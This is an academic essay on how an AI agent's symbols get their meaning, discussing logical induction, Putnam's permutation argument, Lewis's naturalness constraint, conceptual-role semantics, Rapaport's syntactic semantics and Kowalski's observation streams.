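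Traders try to make money from the agent's mistakes. Each trader is a program with limited time each day to decide what to buy and sell. We value its shares under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits the market.

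Suppose the agent prices both φ and ¬φ at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.20 and owes $1 whichever sentence is true, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents. If the agent made this mistake every day, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so an agent that meets the criterion must eventually stop making it. But the criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so it allows the mistake for a while, and an agent that hasn't yet had time to think can still meet it.

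Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion, although theirs is far too slow for practical use. They also proved that the price of each sentence converges to a limit and that these limits are coherent, meaning they are the probabilities we would get by giving weights to the complete theories compatible with the axioms. (A complete theory contains either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ.) The limit is $1 for theorems, $0 for sentences that the axioms refute, and somewhere in between for sentences that the axioms leave open.

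These limiting prices are closely related to model theory. Every consistent complete theory has a model, so the prices amount to weights on kinds of models, which a plain set of models doesn't provide. For arithmetic, however, no program can produce prices that are coherent for all sentences on any particular day. If one could, another program could use those prices to work out a complete and consistent extension of the axioms, and mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. The agent can only approach coherence. Still, if some program can quickly generate an endless list of theorems, the agent learns to price them near $1 as they come up, even if proving each one would take far longer.

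The criterion is of little use for finding out what an agent believes today, because changing its prices on any finite number of days makes no difference to whether it meets the criterion. The agent could price "8,051 is not prime" at 2 cents on day 1,000 and still be a logical inductor. To find out what it believes on that day, we have to look at the prices its program has produced. The criterion also refers to processing, because it depends on how much computing time the traders have.

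Logical induction also does not help an agent with contradictory axioms. If the process that supplies the theorems proves both Box(b) and ¬Box(b), no assignment of truth values is compatible with both. From then on, no trader's shares can be valued, so no trader can exploit the market and the agent can set any prices.

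## Do the models settle what the symbols are about?

A description of a machine's beliefs assumes that Box stands for boxes and b for some particular object, whether the machine holds Box(b) outright, in one frame of mind or at a price of 60 cents. Nothing in the machine's memory guarantees this. In the two-object example, what the names a and b stand for was fixed by stipulation. Without that stipulation, the same sentences have models in which they are about the wrong things, and no further sentences can exclude those models.

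### Swapping the objects

Suppose the two objects are a blue box and a red ball. The designer uses a for the box and b for the ball. Now take the designer's interpretation and put the ball wherever it has the box, and the box wherever it has the ball:

| Symbol | Designer's interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a | the box | the ball |
| b | the ball | the box |
| Blue | the set containing only the box | the set containing only the ball |
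| Box | the set containing only the box | the set containing only the ball |

Before the swap, Blue(a) was true because the box belongs to the set containing the box. After the swap, it is true because the ball belongs to the set containing the ball. Box(b) is false both times, and "everything blue is a box" is true both times because Blue and Box still stand for the same set as each other. The objects haven't changed, only what the symbols stand for. We could now translate the machine's two sentences as "everything red is a ball" and "the ball is red".

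The trick works for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation of the domain D, a rule that sends each object in D to an object in D so that every object gets used exactly once. Given an interpretation I, define a new one, J:

J(c) = π(I(c)) for every name c

J(P) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(P)} for every one-place predicate P, and likewise for pairs

Since π sends different objects to different objects, J(c) belongs to J(P) exactly when I(c) belongs to I(P), so the simplest sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built with ¬, ∧, ∨ and → keep theirs too, because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. So do sentences built with ∀ and ∃, because π reaches every object in D. Therefore I ⊨ φ if and only if J ⊨ φ, for every sentence φ. With ten objects that each have a name, 10! = 3,628,800 different interpretations make exactly the same sentences of the language true.

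Asking what would have been true in other circumstances doesn't rule out every such swap. If someone had painted the box red, "the box is blue" would have been false and "the ball is red" still true. But a swap can match these truth values too if it reinterprets the words separately in each possible world, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam did in 1981. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe his example, which uses the sentence "A cat is on a mat". If a world contains both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat" stands for cherries there and "mat" for trees. If it contains a cat on a mat but no cherry on a tree, both words have their usual meanings. In all other worlds, they stand for things that make the sentence false. The sentence is then true in exactly the same worlds as before, though in many of them "cat" stands for cherries.

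### Putnam's argument

A permutation changes the objects but preserves their structure. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem shows that first-order sentences often can't fix the structure either. If a list of such sentences has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size, including one whose objects could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. (This assumes that the vocabulary can be numbered too, as any machine's can.) This is surprising in set theory, where one can prove that no numbering covers all the real numbers. If set theory is consistent, it has a model in which somebody outside the model could number everything that counts as a real number. Thoralf Skolem explained that the result about the real numbers is still true in that model, because there it means only that no numbering *inside the model* covers them.

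Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, used such results against metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory which passes every possible test might be false. For scientific theories, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Take an ideal theory, one that is consistent, agrees with everything people could observe and is as simple and coherent as anyone could wish.
2. Since the theory is consistent, it has a model.
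3. Suppose the theory has a name for each observable thing. In the model, replace whatever each of these names stands for with the observable thing itself. Words such as "red" and "hard" now apply correctly to everything observable.
4. This model meets every demand that theory and observation make. If nothing else determines which model people intend, it has as good a claim as any other.
5. So the ideal theory is true in an intended model, and it makes no sense to suppose that it is false.

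The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* adds a step to the argument, using the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to get a model of the same size as the world. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) points out that the argument needs no deep theorem. Any consistent theory has a model, and we can copy that model onto the things in the world as long as there are enough of them. He traces the idea to a 1928 article by M. H. A. Newman. He notes that this works even if the theory isn't ideal, so the argument would make almost any consistent theory true.

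PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam thought such indeterminacy absurd and took it to refute the realism that leads to it, not to show that nobody can refer to cats. He wrote, "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." He held that people understand a language by mastering ways of verifying its sentences.

Putnam also saw that the problem arises for computers. Some psychologists supposed that the brain computes in an internal language, "mentalese", and uses it to represent the outside world. Its predicates would then have to stand for sets of external things. But a program for using such a language refers only to what is inside the computer, and Putnam asked how the language could be connected to external things at all. The same question applies to Nilsson's painting robot, whose instructions refer to strings in its memory and never to boxes.

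### What Tarski left out

Tarski's theory of truth seems to connect words with things, since it makes Blue(a) true when the object that a stands for is among the things Blue applies to. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, argued that the theory explains only part of this connection. Tarski explained the truth of whole sentences in terms of what their names and predicates stand for, but he offered little more than a list of what each name and predicate stands for. A list for German names would begin by pairing "Frankreich" with France and "Deutschland" with Germany. For our machine, the list would pair a with the box and b with the ball.

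Field compares this with valence, a number that chemists assign to each element to predict how it combines with others. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have defined valence with a list, giving +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur and so on. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained why potassium's valence is +1. Scientists found the explanation early in the twentieth century, in the structure of atoms. Field remarks that if a list were enough, one could reconcile witchcraft with physics by listing every witch and victim, provided that witches cast only a finite number of spells.

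He does not think Tarski's result trivial, since model theorists need it to study how the truth of sentences varies with what the words stand for. But the designer's list and the swapped list give every sentence the same truth value, so something other than truth values must make one of them the right list.

In a related argument, the philosopher Ernest LePore said in 1983 that understanding a sentence requires knowing the conditions under which it is true, whereas model-theoretic semantics gives only the conditions under which it is true *in an interpretation*. For example, a night guard who has learned all the semantic rules for a robot's language might receive the message Box(b) from inside a locked warehouse. The guard would know that, for any interpretation I, the message is true in I when I(b) belongs to I(Box), but would not know whether the robot has found a box, a ball or something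 else.

Field suggests that people first developed the notion of truth to prevent this kind of helplessness. If a reliable friend comes back from Alabama and reports a foot of snow there, we conclude that there probably was. We can do this only because we know how the truth of the friend's words depends on the snow. A logicist could give the guard the same kind of knowledge by adding that, in the intended interpretation, Box stands for boxes. The added statement would solve the guard's problem, but without using the other interpretations.

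Abbott and Hauser think such complaints expect too much of the theory. They were answering the linguist George Lakoff, who had used Putnam's argument against model-theoretic accounts of natural language and objected that "Meaningless structures cannot give meaning to meaningless symbols." Abbott and Hauser reply that linguists who use models never meant to explain where meaning comes from. These linguists assume that words stand for things and work out how the meaning of a sentence depends on what its words stand for. Similarly, biologists can study how species evolve without explaining how life began. This is a good defence of linguists, but a logicist who adopts it gives up the constitutive claim that model-theoretic semantics explains what it is for an agent to believe something.

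### Content borrowed from the designer

If a designer wrote the machine's sentences, choosing between the box and the ball is easy, because the designer meant the box. Nilsson's intended model is the one the designer has in mind, so the machine's symbols get their content from the designer's thoughts. A railway timetable is about trains in the same way, even though it has no thoughts of its own.

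Content borrowed from a designer is good enough for timetables and many databases, but a theory of belief must also explain what the designer's own thoughts are about. If the designer's brain also works with internal sentences, we can swap the objects those sentences refer to as well, and there is no second designer to settle which objects are the right ones.

It also gives no answer for a system whose beliefs nobody wrote. With an animal, there is no designer's intention to appeal to. With a network, people choose training examples and a way of scoring the results, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the network. Suppose they want the network to recognise boxes in photographs, but every box in the training photographs carried the same company logo, and the network has learned to respond to the logo. From the trainers' intention we can learn what they want the label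 "box" to mean when the network produces it, but not whether the internal state that leads to the label is about boxes or logos. If we relied on their intention to decide that, we would probably get it wrong.

### More axioms

Nilsson and Hayes both hoped to exclude unwanted models by adding sentences, but this excludes only some of them. The designer of the two-object machine could add that a and b are different, that nothing else exists, that a is a box and that b is neither blue nor a box. These additions settle the truth value of every sentence in the machine's language and give all the models the same structure. But the models still include the swapped interpretation, as well as ones whose two objects are planets or numbers.

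Some philosophers of mathematics have turned to second-order logic, which can generalise over sets of objects as well as objects, and can fix some infinite structures that first-order logic cannot. Putnam replies that the phrase "every set" also needs an interpretation, and that the rules for using it don't exclude models in which it covers only some of the sets. The permutation argument applies even if we grant the intended meaning of "every set", because permuting the objects preserves the structure.

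Nilsson could say that he asked only that the differences between the remaining models not matter for the machine's purposes. The swap changes no inference or action, so as an engineer he can ignore it. But we can't ignore it if we want to know what the machine believes, because a belief about the box is different from a belief about the ball.

Hayes's test is stricter because it requires the symbol for boxes to stand for boxes in *every* model of the theory. If arbitrarily permuted models count, no theory of boxes can pass, however many axioms it has. Hayes could count only models that match the symbols with the right things in the world, but he would then have to say what makes those things the right ones.

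### Causes

The camera is the obvious candidate for settling what a stands for. Light from the box reaches it, which causes the machine to store Blue(a). The ball plays no part in this, so it is natural to say that a stands for the box. Field saw new hope for a real explanation of reference in the causal theories that Saul Kripke and others were then developing, although he doubted that purely causal theories would succeed.

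Putnam, who had helped develop these theories, answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose s is the camera's signal and we add the sentence Causes(a, s) to the machine's memory. On the designer's interpretation, Causes stands for the relation that holds between the box and s. After the swap, it stands for a relation between the ball and s. Since a now stands for the ball, the sentence is still true, even though the ball did not cause the signal. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* says that causality, which was supposed to anchor language in reality, becomes just another relation.

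Lewis replies that Putnam has misunderstood what a causal constraint is. The constraint requires the symbols to stand for things that really are connected with them in the right way, whether or not the interpretation makes any sentences about causes true. For example, light travels from the box to the camera even if the machine has no word for causes.

Putnam can ask how Lewis's own word "cause" comes to stand for causation. Lewis thinks the rules of debate unfairly favour sceptics here. The sceptic can ask what the words in any answer refer to, so Lewis can never win, even if his answer is correct and his words refer in just the way he describes. He also asks why Putnam doesn't raise the same objection against philosophers who credit the mind with a mysterious power to grasp things. If holding a cat called Nana in our hands doesn't help us refer to her, Lewis doesn't see why grasping her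 with "noetic rays" would.

Lewis has the stronger argument here, at least where machines are concerned. An engineer who wonders what the symbol *a* stands for can check in the warehouse where the light comes from. The engineer already speaks a language with words for boxes, balls and causes. A general doubt about whether any words refer to anything gives no special reason to doubt that the machine's symbols do.

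But the reply shows only that some causal constraint could determine what the symbols refer to, not which constraint does. The lamp, the light, the lens and the box all help cause Blue(a), and Putnam observes that the main cause of most people's beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks. A theory that derives meaning from perception and action has to explain why a stands for the box rather than the lamp.

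### Natural classes

Lewis preferred another constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. He thinks words tend to stand for classes that follow real similarities in nature. Only a small minority of classes do, and most are arbitrary collections, such as the class containing a certain shoe, a sparrow and some coffee. Naturalness comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural one than green things. The best interpretation balances the naturalness of what the words stand for against how much of the speaker's theory it makes true.

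If a warehouse holds 500 boxes and 500 balls, and a permutation swaps one box with one ball, the symbol "box" then stands for 499 boxes and a ball. Lewis's constraint counts against this interpretation because that class is arbitrary.

Lewis's constraint is good at eliminating bizarre interpretations, but it does little to eliminate wrong ones that are just as natural as the right one. In the two-object example, Blue can stand for red things and Box for balls after the swap, and these classes are no less natural than the ones they replace. Naturalness also doesn't help with the two identical machines. Their designers used the same predicates for boxes and green things in one case and for whales and mammals in the other, and the classes of whales and mammals are at least as natural as those of boxes and green things.

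Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". He could also object that the word "natural" can itself be reinterpreted, and Lewis gives the same answer as before, that the classes have to *be* natural, whatever anyone's theory of naturalness says. In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen points out that this answer requires accepting that classes are real and really do divide into natural and arbitrary ones. According to Williams (2005), the constraint follows from three independently supported ideas, so it is not ad hoc, but it has severe limitations.

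Lewis would have preferred to explain what thoughts are about first and the meanings of words afterwards. He followed Putnam in starting with words because he expected the same problem to arise for thoughts. So an agent that stores no sentences doesn't escape the problem, because something still has to connect its internal states with boxes rather than balls. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, regards the reply to Putnam as Lewis's most detailed treatment of how thoughts come to be about things.

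### What the gap does to the three claims

The constitutive claim fails. If believing that the box is blue consisted in having sentences with certain models, it would be no different from having a belief about the ball. A logicist could revise the claim to say that belief consists in having such sentences *under the correct interpretation*. But then whatever makes that interpretation correct would explain what the belief is about. Lewis and Putnam disagree about almost everything else here, but both think something outside the models makes an interpretation correct. Lewis appeals to real similarities between things, and to some extent to causes, while Putnam appeals to how people use their language.

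The descriptive claim, that we need model-theoretic semantics to state exactly what an agent believes, is easier to defend. Some reinterpretations don't affect a description by possible worlds. When Putnam reinterprets "cat" and "mat" separately in each world, "a cat is on a mat" remains true in the same worlds. In a milder example from ordinary English, Abbott and Hauser point out that "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" have the same truth conditions, though "taller" and "shorter" don't mean the same thing. Other reinterpretations do change the worlds, as when Blue(a) is taken to mean that the ball is red. The models of a knowledge base can't rule these out, so they don't by themselves determine which worlds are compatible with the agent's beliefs.

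A logicist can still state the beliefs exactly once something else has settled what the symbols stand for. The critics' alternatives don't settle this either. A list of the machine's sentences and inference rules, like the one Konolige used, leaves open whether *a* stands for the box or the ball. Abbott and Hauser point out that, in any semantic framework, fixing the truth conditions of sentences does not fix what the words refer to.

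The design claim, about checking and improving a system, is hardly affected, because designers know what they mean by their own symbols. McDermott could find the fault in the rule about the vase because he had decided what At stood for. Someone who wants to check a trained network in the same way must first find out what its internal states stand for.

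## Could meaning come from the inferences an agent makes?

If models don't determine what a symbol means, perhaps the way an agent reasons with it does. The word "and" is the easiest case. Suppose someone infers "p and q" from p together with q, and infers both p and q from "p and q". We would have little reason to think this person means *or*. Functional-role semantics extends this idea to every symbol, holding that a symbol gets its meaning from its role in the agent's thinking. In the inferential form of the theory, that role consists of the inferences the symbol takes part in.

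Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, gives the vocabulary of physics as another example. Nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" without circularity, and students learn these words by using them to solve problems. For Block, a word's role includes both the inferences an agent makes and those it would make in other circumstances.

His earlier paper, *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986), describes the role of an arrow in the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" if, for example:

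- with "Felix is a cat", the sentence tends to make the agent write down "Felix is an animal";
- with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to make the agent write down "Felix is not a cat";
- when the question is whether Felix is an animal, it tends to make the agent look for "Felix is a cat".

The two robots that stored equivalent sentences about blue things had only modus ponens and the rule for instances. Their arrow passes the first of these tests but fails the second, so by Block's standard it is at best a weak version of "if … then". The rules for truth in an interpretation, however, give the arrow its full meaning no matter how little the robots do with it.

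Birnbaum has a stricter version, in which a term's meaning depends on the inferences "it actually licenses in practice", not on those it could license in principle. He says the concept *prime number* doesn't mean the same to him as to a number theorist, and that it would change for him if he studied some number theory. This version suits agents with limited time, because it allows that an agent who can find the factors of 8,051 has a different concept from one who stores the same axioms but can't.

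But suppose Birnbaum takes the course and learns that there are infinitely many primes. We would normally say he has learned something new about the numbers he already had in mind. If his concept changed as he learned this, it is hard to say what he learned it about.

### Roles that stop at the skin

Block compares a thought's conceptual role with the culinary role of herring. Herring may occasionally amuse penguins, but their culinary role includes only what they do in connection with human dining. Similarly, a thought's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that contribute to inference, decisions and the like.

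Roles of this kind capture a difference that truth conditions miss. When Block says "I am in danger of being run over", his sentence is true in the same circumstances as "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". Believing the first is sure to make him jump, but if he thinks he is Napoleon, he could believe the second without realizing that he is the one in danger.

The machine's inferences don't distinguish the box from the ball, however. When we swapped what its symbols stood for, its sentences and inferences stayed the same. Putnam made a similar point about people in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that another liquid, XYZ, takes the place of water. In Block's version, he and his double both notice that their trousers are on fire, think "water puts out fires" and jump into a pool. The role that "water" plays in their heads explains why both jump. But one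 is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ, so that role can't be all there is to meaning.

Block therefore divides meaning into two factors. One is a symbol's role inside the head, which he calls "short-armed" because it ends at the sense organs and muscles. The other connects the symbol with things outside, perhaps through causes. Gilbert Harman prefers a single "long-armed" role that extends into the world. For him, part of what makes something the concept *red* is that it is involved in perceiving red objects.

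Block doubts that this avoids a second factor. Suppose an astronaut from Earth lands in a sea of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water." At that moment the astronaut's word is in contact with XYZ, which would seem to make the message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he counts the liquid that the astronaut *normally* uses the word for. For a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches, he counts the role that "elm" plays in the minds of people who can. Block suspects that Harman is rebuilding a theory of reference piece by piece, which would make their dispute merely verbal. In either version, something besides inference has to connect the symbol with the box.

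### Procedures and Napoleon

AI had its own form of the theory. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, William Woods proposed representing the meaning of an English sentence as a procedure that a computer can carry out, and several programs for querying databases were based on this idea. For instance, "Does any flight leave Boston before noon?" might become an instruction to go through a list of flights and check the departure times. *Procedural semantics* (Johnson-Laird, 1977) turned the idea into a psychological theory modelled on programming languages, in which understanding a sentence is like compiling a program that the listener may then run.

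Jerry Fodor attacked the theory in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). In a passage that Block quotes, a character claims that the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" is an instruction to find out whether the sentence "Napoleon won at Waterloo" occurs in a certain volume in the New York Public Library. Granny replies that the question then wouldn't even be about Napoleon, and indeed a computer following the instruction would find only more words, however long it searched.

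Block replies that this damages only a theory in which the procedure has to determine what the sentence is about. In his own theory, the second factor determines that. The reply works, but accepting it means that a procedural theory no longer explains by itself why the question concerns a French emperor.

Jon Barwise, a logician who worked on the meaning of natural language, makes a different complaint in *Some Computational Aspects of Situation Semantics*, that programs are the sort of thing "to HAVE meanings, not to BE meanings". For example, one program might double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two. Their instructions differ, but both relate 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on, and Barwise takes this relation to be what a program means. If we gave another program as the meaning, we would still have to say what that program means. Similarly, he thinks sentences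 get their meaning from the relations they let us express between things in the world.

Some proceduralists would agree. Another paper called *Procedural semantics*, by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, proposes that properties are abstractions from procedures. For example, botanists may have two ways of testing whether a flower is a hybrid. On his view, being a hybrid is what the tests have in common.

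Barwise's view gives the better answer about prime numbers. Birnbaum and the number theorist may test a number in very different ways, but they sort the same numbers into primes and non-primes, which is why one can correct the other. However, Barwise's view doesn't account for the ability to finish the test. The relation is the same whether a program takes a second or a century.

Barwise was not defending standard model theory, which he thought demanded too much information. A possible world settles every fact, so describing meanings by possible worlds makes the meaning of even one adverb, such as "rapidly", an enormous object. With only ten individuals and five worlds, a verb like "talk" has 2⁵⁰ possible meanings, and the adverb has 2⁵⁰ raised to the power 2⁵⁰. Yet someone who says "The dog with the red collar belongs to my son" is saying nothing about the dogs of Tibet. Barwise and John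 Perry therefore used situations, which settle some facts and leave others open. One can agree with Barwise that meaning relates language to the world and still reject complete interpretations.

The procedures themselves also needed a semantics. Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat (1995) gave Woods's notation a formal definition in *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics* because, they note, nobody had ever defined it completely. Published accounts relied heavily on how the programming language Lisp executed it.

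### Cassie's network

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, accepts that one can distinguish two factors but thinks we need only the inner one to explain understanding. He calls his theory syntactic semantics. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, bases it on three theses:

1. Semantics relates symbols to what they stand for. If we put representations of those things into the same system as the symbols, semantics becomes a study of relations among symbols, which is syntax.
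2. We understand one domain in terms of another that we already understand. This has to stop somewhere, with a domain we understand simply by being good at manipulating its symbols.
3. To explain how an agent thinks, we need only the agent's own point of view.

High-school algebra illustrates the second thesis. A pupil can think of an equation as a pair of scales that must stay balanced, but can also just learn the rules for moving symbols from one side to the other.

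Rapaport's example is Cassie, a program whose mind is a network of connected nodes. When another agent, Oscar, says that something is round, Cassie creates a node for the thing and links it to her node for roundness. When she learns that round things have curved surfaces, she adds a link for that too. Her node for roundness gets its meaning from its place in the whole network. Cassie cannot check whether her word "round" stands for an actual round object. Oscar can claim that it does, but only by relating his node for her word to his node for the object.

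A node with no links would mean very little. Rapaport compares it to a message that a patient carries from a doctor to a dentist. The doctor and dentist understand the message because they can connect it with other things they know, but the patient can't.

He also quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who reached the opposite conclusion to Nilsson's about names like G011. If a knowledge base is large enough, they said, we could rename every predicate G001, G002 and so on, and still work out what each original name must have been. This is plausible, because although "Every G011 is a G023" could be about boxes or whales, few subjects would fit a million sentences about G011. But Lenat and Feigenbaum add that we would do this "using our knowledge of the world". We would be comparing the network with boxes and whales as we know them, which is the outside view that Rapaport considers unnecessary.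 His theory explains how Cassie can reason and talk sensibly about round things, but he agrees that we have to look at her from outside to say whether her beliefs are *true*.

### Kowalski's stream of sentences

Kowalski tries to do without the outside view even for truth. He imagines an agent whose beliefs are sentences in an internal language and whose experience arrives as a never-ending stream of further sentences. If the agent notices smoke coming from the kitchen, it might receive these:

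isa(smoke1, smoke)

isa(kitchen1, kitchen)

coming-from(smoke1, kitchen1, time1)

Kowalski calls them observational sentences. The agent also has theoretical sentences, which don't correspond directly to anything it observes. Two examples are that wherever there is smoke, an earlier ignition caused it, and that a fire soon follows every ignition. From these, the agent concludes that there is or soon will be a fire in the kitchen. If it later receives a sentence reporting fire there, the conclusion counts as true, because the derived sentence matches the observed one. A report of a smoke machine would probably refute the conclusion.

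Truth in this account is a relation between sentences, not between a sentence and the kitchen. What matters most to Kowalski is how the agent assimilates each new input. He distinguishes four cases, which the table illustrates with inputs that might follow the smoke:

| How the input relates to the agent's theory | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The theory already implies it | There is fire in the kitchen | It leaves the theory as it is, but can record that the beliefs about smoke and ignition have proved useful |
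| It makes part of the theory redundant | The cat is in the kitchen, when the theory says that the cat is indoors and that the kitchen is indoors | It stores the input and drops "the cat is indoors", which now follows |
| It contradicts the theory | The smoke comes from a smoke machine, and nothing has ignited | It rejects the input or revises a belief, such as the one that all smoke comes from ignition |
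| None of these | The kitchen floor is wet | It stores the input, or an explanation that implies it, such as a leaking pipe |

In the third case, the agent can often restore consistency in more than one way. It can consider how useful each belief has been so far, and it may have to explore several revisions in parallel. Kowalski remarks that an observer might then get the false impression that the agent holds incompatible beliefs.

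The agent has to deal with most inputs before the next one arrives, so it classifies each input by whatever it can deduce in the time available. This account naturally describes agents with limited reasoning. If someone tells an agent that 8,051 is not prime and the agent has no time to check, it treats this as new information, even though its axioms imply it. A contradiction can likewise remain in memory unnoticed and do no harm. Kowalski suggests that an inconsistent knowledge base with many useful consequences could be more "logical" than a consistent one with few.

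### Is there still a model in it?

Kowalski also wants to define entailment without models. He replaces interpretations with all the complete, error-free streams of observations an agent could conceivably receive.

Take Δ to be "everything blue is a box" and "a is blue". To show that Δ entails Box(a), we add the denial ¬Box(a) and go through the possible streams:

- If the stream reports that a is not blue, it contradicts "a is blue".
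- If it reports that a is blue and not a box, it contradicts "everything blue is a box".
- If it reports that a is blue and a box, it contradicts ¬Box(a).

Every stream contradicts something, so none makes Δ true and Box(a) false. We never had to mention any objects.

But these streams resemble model-theoretic interpretations. In the two-object world, a complete stream has to determine whether each of Blue(a), Box(a), Blue(b) and Box(b) is true. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible streams, one for each of the 16 interpretations, and exactly three of them agree with Δ, one for each of its three models. Kowalski acknowledges the resemblance. His complete streams correspond one to one with what logicians call Herbrand interpretations, in which each name in effect stands for itself. So he does rely on something like a model to define entailment, but he drops the assumption that objects exist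 behind the names.

This affects the word "everything". In a complete stream, "everything is a box" counts as true if the stream reports a box for every name in it. If a and b are the only names and both are boxes, the sentence is true even if there is a ball without a name in the corner. An ordinary interpretation can include the ball, and the sentence is then false.

The source of an agent's input stream matters more for truth. Kowalski considers it "both unnecessary and unhelpful" to ask where the stream comes from. For all the agent can tell, the source might be a virtual reality. Suppose that a burglar makes a security camera replay last night's pictures while the kitchen burns. The agent believes that there is no fire, and its belief agrees perfectly with its inputs. If truth is only agreement with inputs, the belief is true for as long as the recording lasts. Kowalski explains hallucinations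 as inputs that don't fit with the rest, but that explanation doesn't cover the recording, which fits very well.

Kowalski is right that the agent can't step outside its own inputs to compare them with the kitchen. But the kitchen's owners can compare the agent's belief with the kitchen, and they would call the belief false. They would also say that it was about their kitchen. Kowalski's account doesn't explain this, because it begins after the camera's signal has become a sentence. He admits that he has also said very little about how the agent acts on its environment.

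### If every inference matters

In the early 1990s, Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that theories like these make it impossible to share a concept. Suppose you infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and I don't. If every inference contributes to a word's meaning, as meaning holism claims, we mean different things by "tiger", and by every word whose inferences involve tigers. Rapaport (2002), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, quotes their list of holism's consequences: no two people ever share a belief, nobody can translate anything, and nobody can ever change their mind. If I decided that tigers are dangerous, my word "tiger" would change meaning, so I wouldn't have rejected my earlier belief.

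The obvious remedy is to count only some inferences as part of a word's meaning. Perhaps the inference from "tiger" to "animal" is part of the meaning, while the inference to "dangerous" is just information about tigers. Many philosophers have doubted that anyone can draw this line in a principled way. Block adds that if we count only the inferences that seem to hold by definition, such as the one from "cat" to "animal", and exclude those like "probably able to purr", then "cat" ends up with the same meaning as "dog". He would rather ask how similar two meanings are than whether they are the same, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief.

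It is also hard to explain how the meanings of words combine if meaning comes from inferences. Someone who thinks that rattling snakes are especially dangerous infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake", but perhaps not from "rattling" or "snake" alone. Fodor and Lepore conclude that the inferential role of the phrase doesn't depend only on the roles of its words, although people seem to understand new phrases by understanding the words. Block answers that one can either leave this inference out of the meaning or count it as part of the role of both words. Model-theoretic semantics avoids the problem because it treats rattling snakes as the things that belong to both the set of rattling things and the set of snakes.

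Rapaport accepts that no two people ever mean exactly the same thing, and cites Bertrand Russell, who thought this was fortunate. Someone who has walked along Piccadilly attaches more meaning to the name than someone who has never been to London. If they could talk only when they meant exactly the same thing, the first could tell the second nothing about Piccadilly. According to Rapaport, speakers understand each other well enough because they negotiate, ignoring small misunderstandings and talking until the larger ones go away. If Cassie uses a word strangely, Oscar can't reprogram her, so he must ask her what she means.

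This describes conversation well, and it shows that holism needn't make communication impossible. But Oscar understands Cassie's explanation only through his own network, so they only reach a point where neither notices any more trouble. The two identical machines, one whose designer had boxes in mind and one whose designer had whales in mind, would never notice any trouble at all. They could question each other about G011 and agree on every answer while still talking about different things.

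Some people who build language systems thought that Fodor and Lepore's attack called for no concessions. In *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, Yorick Wilks calls inferential-role semantics a perfectly reasonable doctrine and points to its successes in machine translation. These show that a program can do useful work with symbols that get their meaning from their inferential roles, though a translation program can be useful without sharing any concept exactly with its users.

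### When is an inference a mistake?

The programmer's rule that led from "b is a box" to "b is blue" was a mistake by the standard of model theory. Suppose instead that the machine's own inferences determine what its symbols mean. With that rule, the machine infers "box" from "blue" and "blue" from "box". Its predicate Blue might then mean something true of all boxes and nothing else, rather than *blue*, and the new rule would be sound. We could excuse almost any bad inference this way, by changing what the symbols mean to make the inference sound.

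Saul Kripke raised the problem for arithmetic in 1982. If someone says that 57 + 65 = 5, we assume they have made a mistake, but they might mean by "+" a function that matches addition except that it gives 5 for these two numbers, and then their answer is correct. Birnbaum's version of the theory is especially vulnerable to this problem because it counts the inferences an agent actually makes. People also make some mistakes systematically. Many gamblers infer from a run of red at roulette that black is due, but it seems wrong to conclude that they mean something unusual by "due".

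Block sees that he has to choose between what people actually infer and some idealised version of it, but he declines to, "in part because I'm not sure what to say". His encyclopedia entry describes two possible solutions. One is to consider people's dispositions to correct themselves. Someone who says 5 will usually take it back after a recount. But people who mean different functions might have all the same dispositions, including dispositions to correct their corrections. The other solution is to idealise, as physicists do when they ignore air resistance in stating the laws of falling bodies. Physicists can say what air resistance is, but to remove the errors from someone's reasoning, we need to know which inferences are errors, and it is hard to see how we could know that without already knowing what their symbols mean.

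Even finding out what an agent has inferred can be difficult. Kowalski gives an example in which John says that all humans are mortal. An agent that trusts John may come to believe it. Another may conclude only that John is a logician or a psychologist, since those are the people who use that sentence as an example. Neither has made a mistake in logic, so a psychologist who sets people logic puzzles can't tell how they reason without knowing what else they believe.

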